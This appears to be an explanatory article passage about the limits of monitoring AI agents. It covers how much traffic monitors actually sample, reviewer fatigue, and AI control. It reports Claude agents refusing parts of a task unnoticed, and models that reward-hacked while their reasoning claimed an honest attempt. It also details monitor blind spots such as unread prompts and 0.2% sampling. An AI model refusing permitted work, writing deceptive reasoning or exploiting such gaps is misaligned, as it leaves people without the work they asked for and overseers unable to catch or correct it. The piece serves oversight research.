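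Anthropic's coverage varies more. According to a summary on the blog ai.rud.is (2026) of the company's August 2026 risk report, one monitor checks all the reasoning and replies from common agent harnesses but doesn't read the prompts, so it could miss a planted instruction unless the agent mentioned it. A second monitor reads both sides of the conversation, but checks only 25% of important tool calls by common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. At 0.2%, an agent would have to misbehave in about 350 separate sessions for the monitor to have an even chance of checking at least one of them.

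A further stage removes false positives and leaves about 50 sessions a week for human reviewers. If each takes an hour to understand, reviewing them is more than a full-time job. AI monitors can read millions of transcripts without getting tired, although a monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. But people still have to review the remaining sessions, and they have too little time and get bored.

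Time is the most obvious limit on human review. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. An agent can produce that much in an afternoon. People can also miss something simple when they have no reason to look. Webull describes a case from Anthropic's August report in which Claude agents refused to do parts of a task, and the staff in charge didn't notice until a manual review three days later.

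Fatigue is harder to measure. If a reviewer reads 50 alerts a day and one in 500 is real, she sees a real one every two weeks on average. By then she has learned that "harmless" is nearly always the right answer. A company can mix known harmful transcripts into the queue to check whether reviewers still recognise them.

Reviewers may also trust an explanation because it is well written. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models with a penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A reviewer who read that reasoning first would probably look at the code less critically. It seems safer to have reviewers judge the actions before they read the explanation, then check its claims against the logs.

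AI control researchers look for ways to limit the harm a model could do if it were working against its operator, without relying on the model's honesty. Similarly, a bank audits its accounts whether or not it trusts the accountant.
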